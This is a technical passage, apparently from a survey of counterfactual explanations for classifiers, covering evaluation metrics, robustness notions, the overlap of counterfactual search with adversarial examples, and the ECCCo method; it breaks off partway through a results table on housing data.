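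Suppose a method makes one attempt for each of 100 factuals. If 40 attempts flip f and 30 of these also flip the surrogate, then FR is 40%, NA is 30/40 = 75%, and NAFR is 30/100 = 30%. With one attempt per factual, NAFR is always the product of FR and NA, here 0.40 × 0.75.

A method can have a high NA even if it rarely flips f. If only two of the 100 attempts flip f and the surrogate's prediction matches on both, NA is 100% but NAFR is 2%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore treat NAFR as a measure of sufficiency as well as fidelity, reasoning that it takes flips on many inputs to learn where a decision boundary lies.

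When a method makes several attempts per factual, NAFR counts only the one to which f gives the highest confidence for the target class, so the product rule no longer holds. For example, if the surrogate rejects the counterfactual of a portrait that f is most confident about, that portrait contributes nothing to NAFR, even if the surrogate accepts another of its counterfactuals.

The stability condition concerns how one classifier responds to inputs near x̃, whereas NA measures how other classifiers respond to x̃ itself. NA is a reasonable substitute if unstable flips tend to occur in small regions that other networks classify differently, but another network can also reproduce a flip because it shares the same weakness.

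### Which feature the edit changes

Two other measures concern the direction of the change. Bender and colleagues demonstrate them on Square, an artificial dataset of images that each show a square on a plain background. The classifier is supposed to judge the square's brightness, but in the training images the background's brightness is correlated with it. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learns to rely mainly on the background's brightness.

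To find out how strongly it does so, one can look at images in which the two features disagree, such as a bright square on a dark background. If the classifier follows the background in 80 of 100 such images, the background is the dominant feature, with a rate of 0.8. The 2025 paper compares this rate, R_true, with the rate R_actual at which the counterfactuals change the dominant feature:

dominant rate = R_actual / R_true

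A method whose counterfactuals change the background in 40% of cases has a dominant rate of 0.4/0.8 = 50%, which correctly suggests that it neglects the classifier's main cue. But a method that changes the background in every counterfactual scores 1/0.8 = 125%. Bender and colleagues treat higher values as better, so this method would rank above one that matches the classifier exactly, even though its counterfactuals never show that the classifier sometimes follows the square. Their own results include a dominant rate of 103.9%.

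The 2026 paper replaces the dominant rate with a score called unbiasedness:

r = (1/ν) · (share of counterfactuals with |Δ| for the dominant feature ≥ |Δ| for the other)

unbiasedness = exp(−|ln r|)

Here ν is the classifier's own rate, 0.8 in the example, and |Δ| is the size of the change in a feature. The second formula equals r when r is at most 1, and 1/r when r is larger. If the background changes at least as much as the square in 80% of the counterfactuals, r is 1 and the score is 100%. If this happens in all of them, r is 1.25 and the score falls to 80%. The score is also 80% if this happens in only 64% of them, since r is then 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The score can no longer exceed 100%, and overshooting and undershooting by the same factor lower it equally.

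A method scores 100% if a fifth of its counterfactuals change mainly the square. The score therefore allows w to differ between images and doesn't require every change to follow a single dominant direction. But because the score is an average over many images, a method could edit the square in the wrong fifth of them, where the classifier was responding to the background, and still get 100%.

To use either measure, someone must name the two competing features beforehand and have a way to measure them in an image. On Square, this measurement is exact because the position of the square is known. For faces, Bender, Kunz and colleagues use a separate network fine-tuned to recognise blondness and maleness, which is more than 90% accurate for every combination of the two. If the classifier relies on a third feature that nobody thought of, measuring unbiasedness cannot reveal it.

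### Following the scores along the change

All the tests so far look at the finished counterfactual. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, introduced a measure that looks at the stages in between, the counterfactual transition metric or COUT. It works as follows:

1. Compute how much each pixel differs between the factual and the counterfactual, and rank the pixels by this difference.
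2. Copy the pixels from the counterfactual into the factual in this order, in T batches.
3. After each batch, record the classifier's probability for the original class c and for the target class c′.
4. Plot both probabilities against the share of the change made so far, and subtract the area under the curve for c from the area under the curve for c′.

With f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁾) as the probability of class k after t batches, the area for one class is

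AUPC_k = (1/T) · Σ ½ · (f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)), summed from t = 0 to T − 1

and COUT = AUPC_c′ − AUPC_c, averaged over the images. It ranges from −1 to 1.

As an example, two counterfactuals for a two-class classifier are each inserted in four batches. For the first, the probability of the target class goes through 0, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. The area under this curve is 0.825, the area for the original class is 0.175, and COUT is their difference, 0.65. For the second, the probability stays at 0 for two batches, then rises to 0.1 after the third and 1 after the last, so COUT is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Both counterfactuals flip the decision with full confidence, but only the first does so through a few strongly changed pixels.

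Khorram and Li tested this on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. A standard adversarial attack and their own method, which uses a generative model, both flipped the decision in at least 99.8% of cases on each dataset. The flip rate therefore did not distinguish the two methods, but COUT did. The attack scored 0.471 on the digits and 0.251 on the clothes, while their method scored 0.948 and 0.906.

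COUT indicates how concentrated the effect of a change is, but it does not test whether the flip is stable. An attack that flipped the decision by changing a handful of pixels would get an excellent score, because the classifier would favor the target class after the first batch of changes. The intermediate images also combine parts of two pictures and may lie off the manifold, so their scores are weak evidence of how the classifier responds to realistic inputs.

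### Other kinds of robustness

Much of the literature uses "robust counterfactual" for something else. The properties differ in what varies and what should stay the same:

| Property | What varies | What should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust response | the counterfactual, among its realistic neighbours | its class |
| Similar explanations for similar inputs | the factual | the counterfactual, approximately |
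| Robustness to imprecise execution | the values a person actually reaches | the decision |
| Robustness to model change | the classifier | the class of the counterfactual |

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, study whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, which they regard as a matter of fairness. If two applicants have nearly the same finances, it would be unfair to tell one that a small raise is enough and the other that they must change several things. They add random noise to the original input, compute a new counterfactual, and measure its expected distance from the old one. A large distance means the explanation is unstable.

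For a linear classifier with two classes and standard normal noise, Artelt and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the closest counterfactuals of an input and its noisy copy is d − 1, where d is the number of features. The closest counterfactual is the input's perpendicular projection onto the boundary. Noise towards or away from the boundary does not move it, and noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it as far as it moves the input. Artelt and colleagues call this result a "curse of dimensionality", but the noise itself has an expected squared length of d, so the explanation moves slightly less than the input does.

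Their experiments compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which had to reach a minimum density for the target class. They used three datasets (wines, breast tumours and handwritten digits) and three simple types of classifier. The plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine combinations. On the wine data, the median distance between the old and new counterfactuals was 74% to 83% smaller for the plausible ones. With softmax regression, for example, it was 1.87 rather than 10.16. On the other two datasets, it was only 4% to 14% smaller.

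One likely reason is that the density condition draws the counterfactuals of different factuals towards the same high-density region. This kind of stability is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method that returned the same photograph for every query would be perfectly stable but explain nothing about the individual portraits.

Instability does not prove that an explanation is wrong. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2023) consider a class that fills a ball of radius r. Two inputs on opposite sides of the centre can be arbitrarily close together, but their nearest counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the ball, 2r apart. Similarly, one of two nearly identical portraits might get darker hair and the other a beard, and both explanations could be faithful. Leofante and Potyka conclude that a method that returns only the closest counterfactual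 cannot always be stable, and propose returning several different ones.

People who act on an explanation may not follow it exactly. Jiang and colleagues mention an applicant whose counterfactual calls for a raise of exactly £5,342.04. The formal requirement is that a small perturbation of x̃ should leave its class unchanged, which is almost the same as the condition on the neighbours, differing only in which neighbours count. Virgolin and Fracaros specify how far each feature could plausibly drift up or down, which gives a box around the counterfactual instead of a ball. In their example, a heart patient can reach the low-risk class by treating high blood pressure, a vitamin deficiency or both. Treating the deficiency requires the smallest change, but normal fluctuations in the body could then return the patient to the high-risk class. Virgolin and Fracaros also accept a counterfactual that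 may fail like this if a small further change would restore the desired class. That makes sense for a patient, but it doesn't affect whether the explanation describes the classifier.

Robustness to model change is closest to what NA measures. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, ask whether a counterfactual will stay in the target class after someone retrains the classifier. Let s(x) be the old classifier's score for the target class, between 0 and 1, and s′(x) the new one's. The decision is favourable from 0.5 upwards. They draw k random points xᵢ around x̃ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and define the stability of x̃ as

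R = (1/k) · Σᵢ (s(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x̃ − xᵢ‖)

where γ limits how steeply the score of any of the classifiers can change. R is high if the surroundings of x̃ have high scores and the classifiers are not too steep. The reasoning behind it is short. The new score at x̃ can be lower than the new score at a nearby point xᵢ by at most γ times the distance between them. Averaging over all k points gives a lower limit for s′(x̃). This limit contains the new classifier's average score around x̃, which is unknown, but Hamman and colleagues show that the old average is unlikely to exceed it by more than a small amount ε. The result is that s′(x̃) ≥ R − ε with a probability of at least

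1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γ₀)²σ²))

where γ₀ is the limit on steepness for the old classifier. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the counterfactual survives with at least this probability.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the retraining. The average score at any point, taken over all the classifiers that retraining might produce, must equal the old score, and the scores may vary only a little on the data manifold. Each new classifier may also differ from the old one by at most about ε/2 on average around x̃, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. No guarantee is possible without such limits, because Hamman and colleagues also prove that for any counterfactual one can construct a classifier that matches the old one almost everywhere and still rejects that counterfactual.

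The bound is also hard to use in high dimensions. With Hamman and colleagues' settings of k = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, and with γ = γ₀ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the probability of failure is below 0.05%. But with 20 features, the random points lie about 0.44 away from x̃ on average, so the mean score around it has to reach about 0.99 for R − ε to be 0.5. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, the average distance would be about 35, and the bound would guarantee nothing unless the classifier were almost flat. Because γ is usually unknown, they replace the penalty with |s(x̃) − s(xᵢ)| in their experiments. This version rewards high and even scores around x̃.

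The theorem gives NA some support by showing that, under its assumptions, a counterfactual with stable surroundings will probably survive a change of classifier. However, users of NA infer stability from survival, and the theorem does not cover that inference. NA also relies on a single surrogate, so each counterfactual can only pass or fail. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) instead considers the probability that a counterfactual keeps its class under a classifier drawn at random from a set of possible ones, for example those trained with new initial weights or slightly different data. It calls the counterfactual δ-robust if this probability is at least δ.

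Hamman and colleagues ran a test of this kind on credit data, training 50 new classifiers for each comparison. Unlike a surrogate, these were trained on the original data rather than on the old classifier's outputs. On HELOC, a collection of home-equity credit applications, the closest counterfactuals kept their class in 38.8% of cases when only the initial weights changed. Adjusting them until their stability was high enough raised this to 98.2%, but increased the average distance from the factual from 0.40 to 1.02. Using the nearest real applicant whom the old classifier had accepted gave a counterfactual that was almost certainly plausible, yet it kept its class in only 51.1% of cases.

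## Why a counterfactual needs both plausibility and a robust response

Even a correct search for the nearest input in another class can produce an attack on the classifier rather than a useful counterfactual explanation, because the same formula yields both.

### One search problem, two uses

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both uses as the same problem of finding the input x′ closest to x that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class. The solution may explain something, like the £45,000 income, or nothing, like the blond portrait with its invisible noise. Browne and Swift call this difference the "explanatory divide" and ask where it comes from if the mathematics is the same.

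Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far the solutions differ. They approximate the score near x by a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b. With a squared Euclidean distance, the search of Wachter and colleagues for a target score s then changes the input by

δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

(Here λ multiplies the distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues multiplied the score term by it.) The attack DeepFool takes the step

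δ = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

Both changes point along w. If the target is the decision boundary (s = 0), they differ only by the λ in the denominator, and the difference vanishes as λ approaches zero.

Counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks still overlap when they use a generative model. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method for tabular data, and the attack NAE ("natural adversarial example") both look for the smallest change to a latent code that flips the decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE is free to change every feature.

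They also compared the methods on two datasets, Adult (48,842 people, with income as the class) and COMPAS (10,000 defendants, with release on bail as the class). For each person, they checked whether a counterfactual method and an attack ranked the changes to the features in the same order. With neural networks as classifiers, the average rank correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generative model, and between 0.63 and 0.74 when one followed gradients and the other used a generative model. The rankings thus depended more on whether a method used a generative model than on whether it was designed to explain the classifier or to fool it.

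### What could separate an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial attacks differ from counterfactual explanations in two ways: attacks use unsuitable distances, and their results do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both differences. A better distance would concentrate the change in a few features, but an attack can make a classifier mislabel most images by changing just one pixel in each. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and an attacker can put them there on purpose.

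Their own answer is that the features must mean something to people, as income and body-mass index do, unlike the redness of one pixel. They consider a counterfactual for a hiring decision explanatory even if it changes only the applicant's race, though it then reveals a reason to disregard the decision.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that attacks also exist where every feature has a meaning. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to own two more pets than she has. In Freiesleben's view, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while the classifier may get a counterfactual right or wrong. A classifier that is right about every input with a true class therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a three redrawn as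 a nine.

Freiesleben also describes a smaller difference. An attack only has to be close enough to the original, but a counterfactual should be as close as possible because any unnecessary change looks like a cause.

This account also explains why the same search tends to give errors for images and useful advice for tables. Training images cover a tiny part of the input space, examples of different classes lie far apart, and the classifier has to assign everything in between to one of a few classes. The nearest input that it assigns to a different class is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier is unreliable there. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, so a small change is more likely to produce a record that the classifier handles well.

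Not all papers use this definition. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which retrains classifiers on counterfactuals, explicitly departs from Freiesleben and defines adversarial examples by the small size of the change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) instead defines them in relation to the manifold, stating that a counterfactual search that leaves the manifold will produce an adversarial example because deep networks behave unpredictably there. If the converse also held, and every adversarial example lay off the manifold, plausibility would be the only condition a counterfactual needs.

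### Adversarial examples among realistic inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested where adversarial examples lie. They used four datasets: handwritten digits from EMNIST, clothes from Fashion-MNIST, CelebA faces labelled "male" or "female", and their own FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because a program can generate every image in FONTS, its manifold is known exactly. For the other datasets, they trained a generative model for each class, combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN. The classifiers were small convolutional networks.

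They first ran an ordinary attack on the pixels of 1,000 test images. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, took up to 40 gradient steps, and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. To find out how far the results had moved from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues computed the closest point on it:

- On FONTS, they searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that came closest to the attacked image, keeping the letter and the typeface fixed. The answer was almost always the original test image.
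- On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through 50 neighbouring images, and computed the closest point in that space.

Across 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS and 3,837 on EMNIST, the distance from the manifold was about as large as the whole change to the image. The attacks had therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle.

Stutz and colleagues also explain why one should expect this. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold. If the loss g is constant there, a small step Δ along the manifold does not change it, so ∇g · Δ = 0. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold.

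The other half of the study restricted the attack to the manifold by changing the latent codes of 2,500 test images by up to 0.3 per entry and decoding the results. The attack still found misclassified images, although these were much harder to find. On EMNIST, 667 of them lay clearly closer to the approximated manifold than the results of the ordinary attack did. An eight lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar, whereas the ordinary attack added noise. The evidence is best for FONTS, where the attack works on the true manifold directly, without a learned model. On CelebA, the generative models were poor, and most of the faces did not look very realistic.

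Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed.

This result shows that plausibility is not sufficient, and Bender and colleagues cite it to make that point. They warn that a search that accepts any on-manifold change that flips the prediction, especially the smallest such change, risks returning an adversarial example. Bechtoldt and Bender repeat the warning for graphs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* also accepts that staying on the manifold does not separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, but defends using a distance to separate them. It measures distance with features from adversarially robust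 networks and argues that a search guided by this distance can reach meaningful counterfactuals.

### What the true class can settle

Stutz and colleagues build the unchanged true class into their formal definition of an on-manifold adversarial example. For an input with label y, they require of the changed version x̃ that

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here f(x̃) is the predicted class, and p(y | x̃) is the probability that an input like x̃ truly belongs to class y. The separate generative models were a way to enforce this. A model that has learned only eights should produce only eights, so if the classifier labels one of its outputs as another digit, the classifier is wrong.

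They also tried using a single generative model for all classes, as most counterfactual methods do. Even with a tighter limit of 0.1 on the change to the code, some images crossed into another true class. These images fail as attacks but are good counterfactuals. A search with a shared generative model can therefore return both real changes of class and classifier errors, and the classifier's score cannot be used to distinguish them.

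A realistic version of the bearded portrait is also an adversarial example by this definition, even if it accurately shows a cue that the classifier uses. The definition separates correct decisions from wrong ones, and an explanation of a flawed classifier has to include some wrong decisions.

### Four counterfactuals for one input

A classifier with two features is enough to show how the conditions come apart. Let x1 measure how light a person's hair is, and let x2 be the strength of a pixel pattern that no real photograph contains. All realistic inputs then lie on the line x2 = 0, with x1 between −3 and 3. The score, positive for "blond", is

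f = x1 + 5·x2 − 1.5·exp(−((x1 − 1)/0.1)²)

Lighter hair raises the score, and the pattern affects it five times as strongly per unit. The last term subtracts up to 1.5 in a narrow band around x1 = 1 and almost nothing elsewhere. On the line, the score is negative for all x1 below 0, as expected, and also in a small pocket from about 0.93 to 1.06. The factual is (2, 0), and its score is 2.

The table compares four counterfactuals. For B and C, the neighbours are the points on the line within 0.2. A and D have no realistic neighbours that close, so for them the table uses all points in the plane within 0.2.

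| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | (2, −0.45) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Realistic | no | yes | yes | no |
| Score f | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Distance from the factual | 0.45 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Neighbours with the same class | 65% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Score from surrogate x1 − 3·x2 | 3.35 | 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Score from surrogate x1 + 4·x2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

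Of the four counterfactuals, only C is both plausible and robust. A is neither, B is plausible but fragile, and D is robust but implausible. B and C have the same score, so requiring a margin could not separate them.

A search that minimises distance never reaches C. Without a manifold constraint, the nearest flip is at about (1.92, −0.38), close to A and only 0.39 from the factual. The DeepFool step leads to the same point, since −2/26 · (1, 5) is about (−0.08, −0.38). If the manifold constraint keeps the search on the line, the nearest flip is at x1 = 1.06, just inside the pocket that contains B. This flip is 0.94 from the factual, while the main boundary is 2 away. With the constraint, the search therefore finds a fragile counterfactual instead of an implausible one.

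By Freiesleben's definition, C would not count as a counterfactual, because closer inputs also flip the decision. Freiesleben allows for such cases, noting that anyone who prefers a more distant input either overlooks a better counterfactual or admits that the distance does not measure relevance properly. Here the second is true. Bender and colleagues make a similar point about a photograph on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint change to unrelated pixels would flip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth explains more.

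The direction of the change does not help identify plausible points in these coordinates. The main boundary, x1 + 5·x2 = 0, has normal (1, 5). The absolute cosine between this normal and the change is 0.98 for A and D but only 0.20 for C, so testing alignment in the whole plane would favour A and D, the two implausible points.

A surrogate classifier, the basis of the non-adversarial rate, is not sufficient on its own either. The surrogate x1 − 3·x2 confirms only C, as desired, but x1 + 4·x2 also confirms D. On realistic inputs, these two surrogates are the same classifier, and both agree with f everywhere outside the pocket. A surrogate x1 + c·x2 confirms D whenever c is greater than 2, and also A if c is greater than about 4.4. Realistic training data contain no information about c. Training the surrogate on images with the pattern added would bring c near 5, and the surrogate would then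 confirm both implausible points, A and D.

Both surrogates reject B because they lack the pocket. A surrogate that imitated f closely enough to reproduce the pocket would accept B, though there is some evidence that this is uncommon for real networks. When Stutz and colleagues tested one network's adversarial examples on another, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes dropped from 80% or more to 10% or less. Agreement between classifiers is therefore a reasonable filter for pockets, but plausibility still needs a separate check.

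The classifier's accuracy reveals little about these problems. If realistic inputs are spread evenly along the line, the pocket contains only about 2% of them, and the coefficient of x2 has no effect on accuracy. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models with a pretrained encoder and a final classifier. Replacing only the final classifier changed the counterfactuals but left accuracy largely the same. The paper attributes the changes in the counterfactuals to how close the decision boundary is to the data and how well the data cover the region around it.

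The true class is also a separate matter. If the correct boundary is at x1 = 0, B is an on-manifold adversarial example and C is classified correctly, so true class and robustness agree. If the correct boundary were at −2, C would be misclassified but still robust, like the bearded portrait. If the boundary were at 1.5, the classifier would be right about B, but only because B lies in the pocket. The definition gives no answer for A and D, because inputs that never occur have no true class in the data.

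Two of the theories Freiesleben reviews about why adversarial examples exist match points in this example. In one, adversarial examples lie in rare, low-probability regions, much like the pocket around B. In another, they exist because decision boundaries are tilted towards the data, so that a short step off the manifold crosses them, as happens at A.

A third theory, by Ilyas and colleagues, fits neither point. They argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the class well across real data but that people do not notice. A flip that used such a pattern could be realistic and hold for many neighbouring images. It would then meet both conditions for fidelity, and the objection would be that nobody can understand it.

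### The argument for requiring both

The case for a joint requirement rests on five premises:

1. An explanation has to support conclusions about more than one input. That the classifier puts x̃ in another class is, by itself, only a fact about x̃.
2. The conclusions people want concern realistic inputs, since those are the ones the classifier has to decide about.
3. The response to an unrealistic input is poor evidence of how the classifier treats realistic ones.
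4. A flip that disappears for similar realistic inputs is also poor evidence.
5. A counterfactual can fail in either of these ways without failing in the other.

A counterfactual that explains a decision must therefore be plausible and produce a robust response. B and D establish the fifth premise. The surrogates, which agree on every realistic input even though one score rises with x2 and the other falls, support the third. Someone who knew only how a classifier responds to the pattern could not work out how it treats hair.

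The third premise could fail for some classifiers. A classifier that is linear in features people understand, for instance, may respond to unrealistic inputs in the same way as to realistic ones. But one would have to check this for each classifier, and the obvious check is to test realistic inputs.

The two requirements are also connected, because robustness as Bender, Kunz and colleagues formally define it is informative only if we know the counterfactual is plausible. Their stability condition covers only neighbours on the manifold. A is 0.45 from the line, so it has no such neighbours within a radius of 0.2, and the condition "all realistic neighbours have the same class" is true because there is nothing to check. Any counterfactual far enough from the manifold passes in this way.

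Separate averages for plausibility and robustness don't determine how many counterfactuals are both, so a direct count of those that pass both tests is necessary. If 60 of 100 counterfactuals are plausible and 60 are robust, the number that are both can be anywhere from 20 to 60.

### A fragile flip is still the classifier's behaviour

One objection to the first premise is that the classifier does put B in the class "not blond", so calling B unfaithful seems odd. B may even be the most useful of the four points to someone auditing errors. If the correct boundary is at x1 = 0, the classifier is right about every realistic input outside the pocket and wrong about every input inside it. B then leads the auditor to all of the classifier's mistakes, while C leads to none.

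Stutz and colleagues provide practical support for this view. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples considerably lowered test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was still clear on EMNIST but smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Freiesleben likewise counts finding bugs and contesting wrong decisions among the uses of counterfactuals, and in both cases one is looking for misclassifications.

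The objection succeeds for an audit, because one example is enough to show that a classifier makes errors on realistic inputs. But explaining why the portrait at x1 = 2 counts as blond requires a claim that holds more widely. B falsely suggests that the classifier's threshold for blond hair is near x1 = 1, when 68% of the realistic inputs within 0.2 of B are still "blond".

Fragile flips are therefore worth keeping in a list of errors, but they should not go to users as explanations. Testing their robustness is also useful to the auditor, because the share of neighbours that flip indicates how large the faulty region is. A region that contains 2% of all inputs needs repair, but repair may not be necessary if the region contains only one image in a billion.

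### An implausible input can reveal a real dependence

The other objection concerns the second and third premises. D correctly shows that the classifier responds strongly to the pixel pattern. Bender and colleagues themselves say that a low-quality counterfactual that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is arguably worth more than a high-quality one that doesn't.

Low image quality and an implausible change are different problems, however. Suppose a search returns the point (−0.5, −0.05), which is C with a trace of the pattern. It is slightly unrealistic and has a score of −0.75. Moving it to the nearest point on the line gives C, where the decision is still "not blond", so the flip did not depend on the flaw. Similarly, a badly drawn beard can be a good explanation if a well-drawn one would also flip the decision. Moving D to the line, by contrast, gives the factual (2, 0)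 with its original class, so D's flip depends entirely on the unrealistic part of the change. Stutz and colleagues found a similar result for ordinary attacks on FONTS: the closest realistic image was nearly always the one they had started from.

Whether D is useful then depends on which inputs the classifier may receive. If x2 is always zero in practice, its coefficient has never affected a decision, including the one about the factual, and an explanation that mentions x2 is misleading. But a new camera might add the pattern to every photograph, or an attacker might add it deliberately, a possibility that Browne and Swift say researchers must take seriously. D would then be an important security warning about what could make the classifier fail, but it would not explain why the classifier decided as it did.

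In Freiesleben's loan example, giving the applicant two more pets can serve several purposes. The change is plausible because such people exist. If the bank's model responds to the number of pets for many applicants, the change in its decision is also robust. The altered application is then a faithful explanation for an auditor, evidence of a bug for the developer, and a way for the applicant to commit fraud.

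### When someone acts on the explanation

Counterfactuals that serve as advice, which the literature calls recourse, can fail in each of these ways. Advice like D is useless because no one can follow it, as with the negative grade averages in the law-school experiment. People can follow advice like B, but it is unreliable because an applicant who nearly reaches the recommended values might still be rejected. Advice like A has both faults, and is what the simplest search is most likely to find.

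Even advice like C can fail. Freiesleben distinguishes changes to a model's input from changes in the world that the input is meant to describe. An applicant may learn that she would have received the loan with €5,000 more in annual salary and one fewer outstanding loan. Making these changes might take her five years, and by then the bank may reject her because of her age or may be using another algorithm. The counterfactual accurately described the model's decision on the day she applied, but it held her age and the model fixed.

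## Whether realistic counterfactuals hide what the model has learned

Most searches for realistic counterfactuals use two models, the classifier and a generative model that keeps the images realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues object that a good generative model can produce a convincing seven for any classifier, including one that would label all sorts of scribbles as sevens. Someone who sees only the convincing seven may conclude that the classifier has learned what sevens look like. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore want a counterfactual to be only as plausible as the classifier permits.

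### The data's distribution and the model's

In Altmeyer and colleagues' example of a nine turned into a seven, the search of Wachter and colleagues produced the almost unchanged nine, and REVISE produced the plausible seven. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that the classifier is confident about, produced the image that looked like an adversarial example. The classifier was a small network with over 90% accuracy, trained without protection against adversarial examples. Altmeyer and colleagues doubt that the best-looking seven is also the most faithful, because it depends on REVISE's autoencoder as well as on the classifier.

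They define the two properties in parallel:

plausible: x′ ∼ p(x | y)

faithful: x′ ∼ p_θ(x | y)

The symbol ∼ means "is a draw from". The true distribution of inputs in the target class y is p(x | y), and p_θ(x | y) is the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. For the digit seven, a plausible counterfactual looks like the sevens people write, while a faithful one looks like a sample from the classifier's learned distribution of sevens. Any input with a density above zero could be a draw, so both definitions exclude little if taken literally. In practice, Altmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the counterfactual's distance to typical draws.

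An ordinary classifier does not draw anything, so p_θ(x | y) needs some explanation. The last layer of a network gives each class k a raw score f_k(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_θ(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(f_j(x))

One can also read each logit as an unnormalized log density, which gives p_θ(x | y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, where the constant Z makes the density integrate to 1. The negative logit, E(x | y) = −f_y(x), is called the energy. Inputs with low energy for "seven" are typical sevens under the model.

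### How ECCCo searches

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues built on this idea is called ECCCo, for energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals. It changes the input by gradient descent to minimise

ℓ(x′, y) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

where the λs set the weights of the last three terms.

- The classification loss ℓ is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability.
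- The distance d keeps the counterfactual close to the factual, as in the original search of Wachter and colleagues.
- The energy E pulls the counterfactual towards inputs with a high logit for the target class. This is the term meant to make it faithful.
- The set-size penalty Ω discourages inputs that the classifier is unsure about.

The last term uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. The method takes labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on and gives each a score of one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. The cut-off q is set so that a chosen share of these scores, say 95%, are at or below it. For a new input, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, an image rated 55% seven and 40% nine gets the set {seven, nine}, and one rated 95% seven gets only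 {seven}. ECCCo uses a smoothed count of the classes in the set, because gradient descent cannot work with a count that jumps from one to two.

This objective includes no generative model. A variant, ECCCo+, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the data vary, and restricts the search to those directions. This reintroduces some information about the data, though much less than an autoencoder would.

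### How Langevin sampling gives an unfaithfulness score

To score a counterfactual, Altmeyer and colleagues need examples of what the classifier treats as typical. They generate them by Langevin sampling, which starts from a random input and repeats the step

x ← x − (φ/2) · ∇E(x | y) + σ · r

where r is fresh random noise. The gradient term moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps all runs from ending at the same point. For the housing and digit data they take 500 steps and generate ten samples for each counterfactual. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is the same average computed with real examples of the target class, so lower is better for both.

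The samples are only rough draws from p_θ. Exact Langevin sampling needs very small steps and noise that matches the step size. Altmeyer and colleagues follow common practice and set the step size and noise separately, with φ = 2 and σ = 0.01. The matching σ for φ = 2 would be √2, about 140 times as large. With so little noise, the procedure is close to plain gradient descent and finds inputs with especially low energy rather than a representative selection.

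The energy may have no minimum. The networks for the housing data use ReLU units, so each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input and, far enough from the data, changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If a logit rises in some direction, the energy falls without limit, Z is infinite, and a sample's final position depends on the number of steps taken. Altmeyer and colleagues report that, without regularisation, the energy term sometimes makes ECCCo overshoot.

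### Results on housing data and digits

The clearest comparison uses California Housing, a tabular dataset with eight features and two classes. Altmeyer and colleagues trained two ensembles of five networks each, one ordinary and one made up of joint energy models, which learn to classify and also to give real examples lower energy than samples they generate themselves. Their accuracies were similar, at 88% and 86%. The table shows averages over 50 runs, each with 100 factuals.

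| Method | Plain ensemble: unfaithfulness | Plain ensemble: implausibility | Joint energy ensemble: unfaithfulness | Joint energy ensemble: implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
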